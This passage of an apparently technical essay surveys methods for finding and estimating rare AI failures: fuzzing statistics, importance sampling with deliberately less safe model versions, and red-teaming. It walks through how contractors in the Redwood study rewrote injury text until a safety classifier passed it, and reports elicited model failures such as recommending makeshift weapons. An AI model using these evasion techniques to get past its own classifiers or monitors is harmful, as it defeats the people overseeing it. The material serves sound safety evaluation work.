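More recent evidence comes from fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used more than four years of processor time to test nearly 300 open-source programs. They ran one fuzzer for six hours on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source software, and on 25 others with known vulnerabilities. They ran another fuzzer on six more programs, usually for 96 hours, and repeated every experiment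 4 to 20 times.

Böhme and Falk estimated what more machines would have found by rescaling the discovery times. If one machine found a bug after 64 minutes, they assumed that 64 machines would have found it after one. They did not account for the difficulty of coordinating the machines, so the number needed is probably higher.

In one study, each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new bugs, so finding linearly more bugs took exponentially more machines. Finding the same bugs again was much easier to speed up. In under a minute, 512 machines could find the bugs that had taken one machine almost six hours. An AI developer can similarly expect to spend much less on checking that old failures are still fixed than on finding new ones.

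Böhme and Falk's result is better for reliability than the power-law example above, though it sounds worse. They count bugs, but a developer usually cares more about the failure rate. They describe the bugs' frequencies as following a power law, but in their simulations the frequencies fall by roughly the same factor from each bug to the next. Hutter shows that the remaining error then falls as 1/*N*. If each failure mode is half as common as the one before, reducing the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many samples but only three or four more fixes. With a power law at *a* = 2, the developer would find new modes faster than Böhme and Falk did, but the failure rate would fall more slowly because many more modes would remain.

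### When the software keeps changing

Böhme and Falk tested versions of programs that did not change. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) studied programs that developers were still changing, using about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions from 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%. By the 26th session, the share fell to 4.9%. After that it declined only slightly, staying around a median of 2.19% even after thousands of sessions.

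If the early decline had continued as a power law, the share would have fallen to about 0.5% by the thousandth session. New bugs probably kept it higher. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 77% of the bugs OSS-Fuzz discovers are recent additions to the code.

AI developers also keep changing their models, and people keep finding new uses for them. A new model may fail in ways the old one didn't, and a kind of failure that almost never mattered in short chats may become common when the model works alone for hours. A developer could therefore keep finding failures at a steady rate for years without the model becoming more reliable, because most of the failures it corrects would be new ones rather than the rare ones that remained after earlier fixes.

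Kato and colleagues also cite a finding that the median bug in OSS-Fuzz lasted 324 days from its introduction to its fix. Almost all of that time passed before the bug was found, since developers typically fixed bugs within two days of detection. Kato and colleagues tried to shorten the delay by predicting which days' code changes were most likely to contain vulnerabilities and scheduling extra tests for those days. In simulations covering 968 vulnerabilities, their best method used 91.6 extra sessions for each vulnerability found, compared with 171.9 for a simple rule that made no predictions. This nearly halves the extra testing, which is useful but offsets only a small part of a hundredfold increase.

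### Estimating what is still unseen

A developer can estimate how often undiscovered failure modes occur without knowing what they are. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows the method from ecologists, who have to estimate how many species they missed when surveying a forest. It is called the Good–Turing estimate:

chance that the next sample is of an unseen kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of samples).

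For example, suppose a developer reads 10,000 replies and finds 20 failures from eight modes. One mode appears seven times, one appears five times, two appear twice each, and four appear once each. Because four modes appear once, the developer can estimate that undiscovered modes cause failures in about 4 of every 10,000 replies. Fixing all eight known modes should therefore reduce the failure rate about fivefold, from about 20 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10,000. The estimate is rough, since the number of modes seen once could easily have been two or six by chance.

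This works because of the formula at the start of the section. The expected number of modes seen exactly once is Σ *Nq*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>*N*−1</sup>. Dividing this number by *N* gives almost exactly the expected failure rate after fixing every mode that has appeared. The developer doesn't need to know whether the modes are equally common or follow a power law.

Böhme applied the estimate to a week of fuzzing on libjpeg-turbo, a program for handling images. He counted the different paths that inputs took through the code, because the fuzzer never found a crash. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the chance was about 0.8 in a million. Doubling the testing had reduced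 the chance ninefold, whereas a power law at *a* = 2 would have reduced it by only about 30%, so the fuzzer was probably running out of paths it could reach.

The number of kinds still unseen is harder to estimate. Böhme estimates it by squaring the number of kinds seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. In the example with eight modes, this gives 4<sup>2</sup>/(2 × 2), or four undiscovered modes. For libjpeg-turbo, the estimated total was about 6,400 paths after 12 hours. After 24 hours it was about 5,200, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

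For an AI developer, a false flag that gets past review will often look like a new failure mode that appeared once, which makes the estimate too high. Counting one mode as several also makes it too high. Failures that the grader can't recognise aren't counted, which makes the estimate too low.

Even so, the method could help a developer work out which of the cases above applies, by comparing the estimate from the first tenth of a sample with the one from the whole sample. If the estimate falls about threefold, the modes probably resemble the power law with *a* = 2. If it falls about tenfold, each further tenfold improvement will take much less effort than under that power law.

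### The "march of nines"

In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Andrej Karpathy called making a system reliable a "march of nines". Going from 90% to 99% reliability adds one nine, and going from 99% to 99.9% adds another. "Every single nine is a constant amount of work," he said. Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, and he estimated that Tesla went through two or three nines in those five years.

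If work means the number of samples, Karpathy's remark holds only if all failure modes are equally common and every fix is complete. That seems unlikely for driving, where some hazards are clearly much rarer than others. But he may have been thinking mainly of engineers' time. If each mode is a fixed fraction as common as the one before, every nine takes the same number of fixes, but finding what to fix takes ten times as much driving as it did for the last nine. A company whose cars covered many more miles each year than the year before might hardly notice the extra driving.

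Cheaper computing could also make each nine take about the same amount of time. With a power law at *a* = 2, each nine requires 100 times as many samples as the last. If the cost of a sample fell 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI's estimate of falling AI costs suggests, a developer with a constant budget could afford the next nine about every 1.8 years. It would take almost nine years at the much slower decline that Zhu measured in market prices. Each nine would also require ten times as many fixes as the last, so engineers or AI models would have to become much faster at making them.

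Karpathy was giving an impression from experience, not a measurement, so his remark can't settle which of these explanations is right.

### Whether AI models resemble software

Some experimental evidence suggests that neural networks also learn common things first and are then held back by a long tail of rare ones. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, trained networks on artificial data in which some features were much more common than others. When the frequencies followed a power law, classification error eventually fell at the rate in the formula above. When the networks had to predict the next token, as language models do, the distribution of features did not affect the eventual rate. Novikov adds that several mechanisms can produce the same curve, so a model that improves along a power law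 doesn't necessarily have a long tail of failure modes.

The biggest difference from software is that one change in training can affect many behaviours. A programmer usually fixes a bug by changing a few lines, which leaves unrelated bugs unfixed. Training a model to be honest about one failed search might also make it more honest about failed calculations. Hutter and Novikov both leave this kind of generalisation out of their formulas.

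Even a little generalisation could greatly reduce the failure rate. Suppose that each fix also removes a random share *g* of the other remaining modes. The remaining failure rate is then roughly the rate without generalisation divided by 1 + *gF*, where *F* is the number of modes the developer would have fixed without generalisation. At *g* = 1%, the power-law model in the table would reach a failure rate of about 1 in a million after 48 million samples, instead of 1 in 100,000. From then on, each tenfold reduction would multiply the total number of samples needed by about 10 instead of 100.

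This is the most serious challenge to premise 3, that each remaining mode needs its own examples. But the calculation assumes that fixes help equally with all modes, including rare ones unrelated to the failure the developer found. In practice, fixes may generalise much more narrowly. Teaching a model not to invent museum opening times may stop it from inventing train times, but probably won't stop it from breaking out of a sandbox. If fixes help only with closely related failures, each group of such failures amounts to one larger mode, and these larger modes may also follow a power law.

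Patel suggested to Karpathy that language models already have much of the general understanding that self-driving teams had to build from scratch. Karpathy was not convinced. He said the models still have many gaps and that it is unclear how much they generalise without further work. Training changes can also make a model forget something it used to do well, and a developer who changes millions of weights at once can't inspect them the way a programmer inspects a few lines of code.

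A developer can also sample failures at rates that don't match how often they occur. Novikov calculates how best to divide a limited number of training examples among four situations that make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of use, assuming one example is enough to master each. With five examples, the best plan gives the rarest situation none. With ten, it gives that situation about 14%, nearly three times its share of use, and as the number of examples grows, it approaches equal shares. To follow such a plan, however, a developer has to know which rare situations to look at.

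## Importance sampling: drawing from a distribution that fails more often

A developer who knows even roughly where a model tends to fail can test those situations more often than they come up in use, as self-driving developers do with simulated traffic. The test then overstates the failure rate, but the developer can correct it if they know how much more often each situation came up in the test than in use. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. The developer draws test situations from a proposal distribution instead of the target distribution found in use, and multiplies each failure by its importance weight, the sample's probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal.

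### How the estimate works

Suppose an assistant's search tool times out in 1% of requests, and the assistant invents a search result in 10% of those requests and never otherwise. The true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, so a random sample of 1,000 requests would contain one failure on average.

The developer instead builds a test in which the tool times out half the time. A test of 1,000 requests then has about 500 timeouts and 50 failures. Timeouts are 50 times as common in the test as in use, so each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 1/50. The weighted failures add up to one, which gives the correct failure rate of one in 1,000 requests. Random sampling would need about 50,000 requests to produce as many failures.

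In general, let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a sample under the target distribution and *Q*(*x*) its probability under the proposal, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the sample is a failure and 0 if not. After *n* draws from the proposal,

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) Σ *h*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) *P*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)/*Q*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>).

The estimate is right on average because a sample that is ten times as likely under the proposal as under the target counts a tenth as much. This holds as long as the proposal gives some probability to every failure that could happen under the target.

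The ideal proposal would draw nothing but failures, in the same proportions in which the real model produces them. Every sample would then have the same weight, equal to the true failure rate, and a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing the failure rate, but it is a useful standard for real ones. Yang and colleagues show how far a proposal falls short of it. If a share *s* of the proposal's samples are failures, then

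relative variance of the estimate = (1 − *s* + *D*)/(*ns*),

where *D* measures how unevenly the proposal covers the different failures. It is zero if the proposal makes all of them more common by the same factor. A good proposal therefore needs a large *s* and a small *D*, and a developer who pushes hard for the first can easily ruin the second.

### Failures that the proposal misses

Suppose the assistant also invents a result in 1 of every 1,000 requests where the search works. Because the search usually works, this doubles the true failure rate to about 2 in 1,000. The developer doesn't know about these failures and makes the tool time out in 99% of test requests, hoping to collect the other failures faster.

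In 1,000 test requests, the timeouts produce about 99 failures. Each has a weight of 1/99, so together they give an estimate of 1 in 1,000. Only about ten requests have a working search, and there is a 99% chance that the assistant handles all ten correctly, which leaves the estimate at half the true rate. The estimate also looks precise, because it comes from 99 failures with equal weights, and its 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in 1,000 excludes the true rate. In the other 1% of tests, the assistant fails on one of the ten requests. That failure has a weight of 99 and raises the estimate to about 100 in 1,000, fifty times too high.

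The average over many such tests is correct, but a developer who runs one test will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low. By the formula above, *D* is about 2,450, and the developer would need about 50 times as many samples as with random sampling to get the same variance. A typical sample shows no sign of this problem. Yang and colleagues point out that the observed weights can look stable while failures that the sample missed carry most of the probability.

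As a safeguard, the developer can draw some of the samples from the target distribution. If a tenth of them come from there, no weight can exceed 10, and the developer needs at most ten times as many samples as with random sampling. This prevents the worst errors but doesn't find the missed failures quickly, since it relies on the random tenth to find them.

Grading mistakes also matter more. In the first test, where half the requests timed out, a request with a working search has a weight of 1.98. If the grader flags one acceptable reply to such a request as a failure, that mistake counts as much as 99 real failures.

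### Learning where a model gets arithmetic wrong

Developers often don't know in advance what the equivalent of a timeout is. The *cross-entropy method* learns it from the failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues applied the method to nine school mathematics problems, each with about 100,000 versions made by changing the names and numbers. In one problem, someone mixes teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in a given ratio, and the model must calculate how many teaspoons of sugar they used.

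The method works as follows.

1. Draw a batch of questions, at first giving every possible name and number an equal chance.
2. Have the model answer them, and keep the questions it gets wrong.
3. Give each of these questions its importance weight, so that a number doesn't seem troublesome merely because the batch contained a lot of it.
4. For each blank in the problem, calculate what share of the weighted failures each value accounts for, and move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares.
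5. After ten rounds, mix in some of the original uniform distribution as a safeguard, and use the result as the proposal.

This works well when a few values cause most of the mistakes, and in some cases a single value caused most of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct made 86% of its mistakes on the sugar problem when the ratio had one part water, because it tended to convert the cup into teaspoons. gpt-oss-20b-low made 82% of its mistakes on a problem about juggling balls when 2/7 of the balls were blue. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made 81% of its mistakes on a problem about harvesting fruit when the field had an area of 35.

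The savings varied widely. For Gemini on the fruit problem, with a majority vote over 16 attempts, the method needed 156 times fewer questions than random sampling for equally precise estimates. The saving fell to 2.75-fold with 8 attempts and 1.06-fold with 4. Qwen's saving on another problem fell from 16.4-fold with 16 attempts to 3.7-fold with 4. The saving for gpt-oss-20b-low never exceeded 6.8-fold, and the method saved nothing in a few settings.

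More attempts help because voting removes random slips and leaves the model's consistent mistakes, which are the ones the method can locate. But people usually ask a model a question once, and Kim, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well then.

The study left out nine of its 27 combinations of model and problem, those in which the model made no mistakes in 100,000 questions. The cross-entropy method can't start without a failure, because a batch that contains none leaves the proposal unchanged and the next batch is no more likely to contain one. The reported savings therefore come from combinations in which failures were common enough to find by random sampling. The lowest rate the study estimated was about 1.7 in 10,000, well above the 1 in 100,000 that "five nines" refers to. Kim, Gu and colleagues found larger savings where failures were rarer, since those failures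 tended to be more concentrated, but they haven't shown that this continues at rates they couldn't measure.

### Free-form text

Writing a reply involves far more choices than filling in a few blanks in a mathematics problem, because the model chooses every token. Researchers who study free-form text usually hold the prompt fixed and use a modified version of the model as the proposal. The importance weight is then a product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the real model is 5% less likely than the proposal to choose each of 200 tokens, the whole reply has a weight of about 1/28,500. Two failures that look equally plausible to a reader can therefore have very different weights.

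*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often five open models give harmful replies by sampling from deliberately less safe versions of them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply. Some of that increase could come from the automated grader, because a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would be enough to flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests. The grader's error rate was probably lower than that, since only 18% of requests drew a flagged reply from another model, Olmo-3-7B. The researchers used a tenth of the requests to choose the most suitable less safe version of each model, then reweighted its replies. With 1,000 replies per request, most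 of their estimates agreed with those from 10,000 replies by the original model.

A second approach, *logit-path extrapolation*, blends the model's token probabilities with those of a less safe version. Researchers measure the failure rate at several blends where failures are common, then extend the trend back to the unmodified model. The logarithm of the failure rate often falls along a nearly straight line, although no theory guarantees that it will.

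Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need to grade replies from only one blend. The token probabilities of the failures at that blend indicate how quickly each failure would become rarer as the blend gets closer to the real model, which gives the slope of the line. They choose the blend by scanning a range of blends without grading any replies. In tests on insecure code, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting. On short pieces of code, the method needed about a quarter as many graded samples as a version of Angell and colleagues' method, but nearly as many samples in total. It therefore helps most when grading is the main expense.

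The same study contains a real example of a confident underestimate. On one programming task, direct sampling found 21 failures, a rate of about 1.2 in 10,000. Reweighting the modified model's failures gave an estimate 77 times too low, with a 95% interval that excluded the true rate. None of the programs that failed in direct sampling had appeared among the modified model's failures, so the modified model was failing in other ways. On another task, a single rare failure pushed the reweighted estimate to 11 times the direct count. Extrapolation did better in both cases, but reweighting was usually more accurate when the modified model failed in the same ways as the real one. Reichherzer and colleagues could tell which case they were in only by comparing with a large direct sample, which importance sampling is meant to avoid.

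Yang and colleagues build the proposal by training a copy of the model in small steps to produce a chosen event more often, while penalising it for drifting too far from the original. They call this iterative unalignment. Unlike the cross-entropy method, it doesn't need a failure to start from, but it does need a signal that rises as the model gets closer to failing. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and delete important files, the signal could be how likely the agent is to issue a delete command, with or without the permissions.

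*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to sample failures more often without modifying the model. The model writes many replies at once, pausing at intervals so that the method can copy the partial replies that seem to be heading towards a failure and drop some of the others. Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial stories look as though they might turn toxic. The method could replace those 10 with 500 copies, each with a fiftieth of the original weight, and keep 500 of the other 990 at about twice the original weight. The total weight of each group stays the same, so the estimate is still right on average.

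| Study | Models | Lowest failure rate estimated | Saving over random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 | About 1 in 10,000 | 10- to 20-fold |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | About 1 in 100,000 | A few thousand samples instead of up to hundreds of thousands |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 | About 1 in a billion | Over 800-fold on GPT-2 Small for single words rarer than 1 in 10 million |
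| Liu and colleagues | TinyStories-33M, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | About 1 in 80,000 | About twofold at best for the rarest event |

The 800-fold figure accounts for the work of training the proposal, but it comes from events such as whether a particular word appears in a short text. Yang and colleagues chose these events because they could calculate the true probabilities accurately. They point out that there is no comparable reference for harmful behaviour at such low rates. For more realistic failures, the evidence so far supports savings of perhaps 10- to 100-fold, at failure rates of about 1 in 100,000 or higher. A tenfold saving offsets a tenfold drop in the failure rate, but if the rate drops further, each estimate takes more work unless the saving also grows.

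Yang and colleagues' results suggest that it can grow. They tested ten events in which GPT-2 Small produced three particular words, with probabilities from about 1 in 150 to 1 in 800,000. Dividing the number of rollouts random sampling needs by the reported savings shows that their method took the equivalent of 66,000 to 71,000 ordinary rollouts for each event, almost all of it to train the proposal. That was about 150 times as much work as random sampling for the most common event, but 35 times less for the rarest. If realistic failures behaved the same way, the work needed to estimate a failure rate would hardly depend on how low the rate was, and premise 2 would be false for estimation.

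Most of these methods for text require access to the model's token probabilities or internal activations, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by varying the prompts and looking only at the replies. The study covered 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and measured wasteful behaviour such as extremely long replies. Its method approaches the rare event in steps. For instance, a developer might keep the tenth of prompts that produce the longest replies, vary them, keep the tenth that now produce the longest replies, and repeat. If three such steps reach the length of interest, the probability of a reply that long is about 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or 1 in 1,000.

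Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 replies for an estimate. But they used a mathematical rule to generate the prompts from another model's vocabulary, so the prompts don't resemble what people type. They say their probabilities are useful for comparing models but shouldn't be read as failure rates in deployment.

### Forecasting the worst query

Even a perfect estimate of how often a model fails on one prompt is little help in predicting how often it will fail on another. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A service that handles a million queries will probably receive some that are much riskier than any in a test of a thousand.

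Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how risky those queries will be. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. The largest values in a sample often follow a simple pattern, according to extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The researchers fit that pattern to the few highest probabilities and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

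Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has a 1 in 10 million chance of drawing a harmful reply. If the pattern suggests that this maximum rises tenfold with each tenfold increase in queries, the forecast for the riskiest of a million queries would be about 1 in 10,000. Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts predicted several kinds of unwanted behaviour when the number of queries grew by up to a factor of 1,000.

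The forecast depends on good estimates for individual test queries, which take a lot of compute when the probabilities are tiny. Jones and colleagues used substitutes, such as the chance that a reply contains certain keywords. Angell and colleagues criticise these as hand-crafted and use their own importance sampling estimates instead, which they say let them accurately predict the average and worst harm on unseen queries. Any such forecast also assumes that deployment queries resemble the test queries. If people start using the model for something new, the riskiest queries may not follow the pattern in the test queries.

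A developer can use the forecast to decide whether a model is ready for a million users. The forecast doesn't provide examples of the failures it predicts, but the developer could reasonably look for them among the riskiest test queries.

### Using the failures as training data

A developer who wants training data can ignore the weights at first and just keep the failures. In the earlier worked example, a confirmed failure costs $3,751 when the model fails once in a million replies. If 5% of the proposal's replies are failures and the grader is equally accurate on those replies, the cost falls to about $1.07, because the developer needs fewer samples and reviews far fewer false flags. More of the proposal's replies would probably be borderline and harder to grade, but even with a much less accurate grader, the cost would be far below $3,751.

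What the developer gets for this money depends on whether the proposal changes the inputs or the model. Kim, Gu and colleagues change only the inputs, so when gpt-oss-20b-low wrongly answers a question about 2/7 of the balls, the unmodified model has made a real mistake on a question someone could ask. They suggest training on the values that cause errors but haven't tested this.

When the proposal is a less safe version of the model, it may produce failures that the real model almost never would. Suppose the real assistant occasionally writes "the website lists a closing time of six" without having looked, while the less safe version makes up entire web pages. The made-up pages do little harm to estimation, because they get negligible weights and only waste samples. But they could mislead a developer who wants failures to train on, because the developer would have thousands of them and might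 work only on correcting a habit the real model doesn't have. Training on them could still help if both habits have the same cause, but the developer would have to test that.

The weights can help here too, because they let a developer compare failures with each other. A failure's absolute probability isn't informative, since any particular 200-word reply is extremely unlikely, even a typical one. If the developer chooses among the failures in proportion to their weights, the result approximates a sample of the real model's own failures, provided that the proposal covers them. The effective number of samples may be much smaller than the number of failures, though. Statisticians estimate it as (Σ*w*)<sup>2</sup>/Σ*w*<sup>2</sup>, where *w* is a failure's weight. If one failure has a weight of 1 and nine others each have a weight of 0.01, the ten together count as about 1.2 samples.

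The method of Liu and colleagues avoids this problem because the unmodified model writes every word. When toxic stories had a probability of about 1 in 80,000, their best version produced them 77% of the time, or about 60,000 times as often. Yet it only halved the number of samples needed to estimate that probability. This is probably because many of the stories began as copies of one another, so a developer would have thousands of failures but perhaps only a few distinct ones.

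The other methods also tend to find failures with little variety. The cross-entropy method is most efficient when one cause dominates, but then most of the failures it collects are repeats of the same mistake. A developer could remove that cause and run the method again to find the next one, but the remaining mistakes might be more scattered, which would make it harder to concentrate the sampling on them.

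All of these methods also require the developer to define failure in advance. A developer with a grader for invented searches can collect them efficiently, but will learn nothing about an agent that posts results to the wrong website. The definition can also change within a category. Liu and colleagues collected samples under one definition of a toxic story, then lowered the threshold so that milder stories counted too. When they reused the samples from two methods that steer the model towards the original kind of failure, the estimates were about 60% too low. The estimates from their own method were mostly within a few percent, because it had kept sampling from the real model throughout.

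### Paying for a new proposal

A proposal also goes out of date. Once the developer trains the model to handle timeouts honestly, they will find few failures in a test full of timeouts and have to work out where the remaining ones are. The three models that Kim, Gu and colleagues tested also failed on different numbers, so the researchers had to run the cross-entropy method separately for each model and each problem, with ten batches of 500 to 100,000 questions every time.

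When a method modifies the model, the model's developer has to do most of the work. Angell and colleagues have to choose a suitable less safe version for each model, and Reichherzer and colleagues need two versions of the same model, one with more safety training than the other. An outside evaluator can do this for an open model but usually not for a commercial one. Developers already have much of what they need because they normally save several versions of a model during training.

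The cost of proposals depends on what the model does, because some tasks cost more per rollout than others. If a proposal takes the equivalent of 68,000 rollouts, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments with three-word events, a developer paying a fifth of a cent per rollout would spend about $136 on each kind of failure. Tracking 100 kinds would cost $13,600 for each new model, which is trivial for a large company. For an agent that costs $2 per rollout, those figures would be $136,000 and $13.6 million. At that price, the developer would have reason to reuse old proposals, even though they would miss some of the new model's failures.

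## Adversarial search: looking for failures on purpose

A developer who wants to find failures but doesn't need to estimate the failure rate can drop importance weights and look for any input that makes the model fail. This is *adversarial search*, which AI developers usually call red-teaming.

Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that the model fails on input *x*, and *P*(*x*) the probability of that input in use. The failure rate is then Σ *P*(*x*)*F*(*x*). In adversarial search, the searcher looks for an *x* with a large *F*(*x*), regardless of *P*(*x*). How much effort this takes depends on how easily the searcher can get from a harmless input to a failing one. A failure that happens once in a trillion conversations may take an afternoon to find if each change to the input gives some sign of progress.

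The searcher can be a person, a person with software that suggests changes, or another AI model. People are slow but can think of new kinds of failure. An automated searcher can try thousands of inputs, grade the replies and build on the inputs that came closest to a failure.

Adversarial search requires someone to define what counts as a failure. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) objects that researchers often use a ready-made grader, such as one for toxic text, which may not fit the way people will use the model. It argues that red-teaming in practice resembles "searching for a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles". In its method, people look through a varied sample of the model's outputs before any search begins.

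### The Redwood study

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied injuries in stories. A language model wrote one-sentence continuations of fan fiction, and a classifier screened them for injuries. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through. The researchers set the classifier to reject any continuation that it rated more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury. This threw out about a quarter of the harmless continuations, but human raters liked the ones that passed about as much as unfiltered ones.

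Before any adversarial training, about 3 in 100,000 accepted continuations contained an injury. The team estimated that finding one by random sampling would take about 30,000 labels and cost about $10,000. Contractors with a search tool found one every 13 minutes, at about $8 each.

The tool showed a contractor a snippet describing an injury that the classifier would normally catch. The contractor rewrote the snippet, keeping the injury, until the classifier accepted it. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

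These aids explain little of the thousandfold saving. Contractors without them took 20 minutes, which would cost about $12 at the same pay, so searching on purpose was already about 800 times cheaper than random sampling. Part of that saving came from the starting point, because only 2.4% of random snippets contained an injury, and a contractor who started with one had a fortyfold advantage before editing anything. Contractors could also rewrite both the story and its continuation into text that the story model would almost never have produced, so the failures they found for $8 were not equivalent to those that random sampling would find for $10,000.

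The researchers trained the classifier on three rounds of attacks. Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples without the tool, GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks to make another 12,514, and contractors with the tool wrote 4,904 more. Reviewers found an actual injury in only 46% of the examples written without the tool, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the examples written with the tool.

After all three rounds, finding a failure took 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without. The trained classifier resisted most of the attacks that had beaten earlier versions. Attacks that beat the trained classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests that training removed weaknesses without adding many new ones.

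But the failure rate on random samples did not clearly fall. The estimate went from 3.0 to 2.2 per 100,000, with 95% intervals of 0 to 7.0 and 0 to 5.6. The team later concluded that its results were weak and that its first announcement had been too positive. It had also taken one researcher only about 40 minutes with the tool to find a continuation beginning "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", which the classifier gave a 0.1% chance of describing an injury.

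The random test was too small to rule out a useful improvement. It would have needed roughly a million labelled snippets, costing more than $300,000, to reliably detect a halving of the failure rate.

The team suggested several reasons for the weak results. It had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so the contractors tended to write borderline injuries, such as a hint that someone had died the day before. Many found a simple trick and could repeat it, because the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the style of the attacks instead of the injuries in them. It was also a small model that hadn't learned much from these examples. With an ordinary 50% threshold, it would have passed more than 99% of a held-out set of rewrites, most of which contained injuries.

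### Cheap failures that nobody would run into

The Redwood results point to a general weakness of search. Random sampling tends to find the most common failure modes first, while search finds the ones easiest for the searcher to reach, some of which may never occur in use. A developer could therefore keep finding failures at $8 each, and fixing them, while users ran into as many failures as before.

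At Redwood's original prices, search is the cheaper source as long as at least one in 1,250 of the failures it finds belongs to a mode that also occurs in ordinary use. Search may well meet this low threshold. If one in 100 of the failures qualifies, each relevant failure costs $800 instead of $10,000. But the developer usually can't tell which failures are relevant, so it has to train on all of them.

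One remedy is to make the searcher prefer natural inputs. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a model to write prompts that draw a chosen reply from another model. Its training objective was

average log *p*(*y*|*x*) + *β*<sub>1</sub> × diversity − *β*<sub>2</sub> × oddness,

where *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the target model answers prompt *x* with the chosen reply *y*. The diversity term is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, and the oddness term is high when the target model would consider the prompts unlikely text.

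In some training runs, the investigator mostly learned to write prompts that told the target model to repeat the wanted sentence, which worked but revealed nothing interesting. To get more varied strategies, Li and colleagues trained the investigator in several rounds and penalised prompts similar to those from earlier rounds. Their investigators made Llama-3.1 8B hallucinate 85% of the time.

If both *β*s equal 1, the ideal investigator writes each prompt with probability proportional to the prompt's own probability times the probability that it leads to the chosen reply. This matches the ideal proposal in importance sampling, except that the prompt's probability comes from the target model's estimate of how likely the text is, not from records of what users type. A fluent prompt can therefore have a high probability even if nobody would ever send it.

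In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of queries instead of single prompts. They argue that the single prompts depend so much on exact wording that users are unlikely to send them. A category might be queries that ask for both prison survival tools and a numbered list. One model writes category descriptions, a second writes realistic queries for each category, and a third grades the target model's replies. The search adjusts only the categories, so the queries stay natural.

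Rahn and colleagues tested seven models against 12 principles, such as not being sexist and not encouraging crime. They excluded queries that openly asked for bad behaviour. GPT-4.1-Mini recommended makeshift weapons and lockpicks to people asking about prison survival, although one of the three example queries drew a harmless list that included "mental resilience". Asked in Chinese for a long timeline of future technology, Llama-3.1-8B predicted that AI would rule humanity. In every setting the researchers tried, their search found categories of queries that drew worse responses than those found by random sampling with the same number of queries.

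This makes the failures much more relevant, but the search can still miss common ones. A category's contribution to the failure rate is its share of all queries times the failure rate within it. Suppose one category makes up 1 in 100,000 queries and the model fails on half of them, while another makes up 1 in 10 queries and the model fails on 1 in 10,000 of them. The large category causes twice as many failures, but the search would select the small one because it scores categories by how bad the replies are, not by how many people send such queries.

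Developers can also give the searcher information about real users. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic sent Transluce anonymised patterns from their users' chats, but not the chats themselves, to make the simulated users more realistic. This reduces the mismatch, but developers still need access to the logs that search was supposed to replace.

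### When unlikely inputs matter

The mismatch matters less if a single failure would be a catastrophe. A failure that happens once in 10 billion replies is hardly worth fixing if an assistant gets a museum's closing time wrong, but it may be the most important one to fix if an agent destroys a hospital's records. Random sampling won't find a failure that rare before release, so the developer can realistically only search for it or try to prevent it without having seen an example.

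The failure rate also matters less if some users are searching for failures themselves. An input that nobody has ever sent can quickly become common if the person who finds it publishes it. Its past frequency is then a poor guide to its future frequency, and the effort an attacker needs is a better measure of safety. Ziegler and colleagues proposed the time needed to find a new failure as one of two substitutes for the failure rate. Their training increased this time from 13 to 26 minutes, which is an improvement but would not deter a determined attacker.

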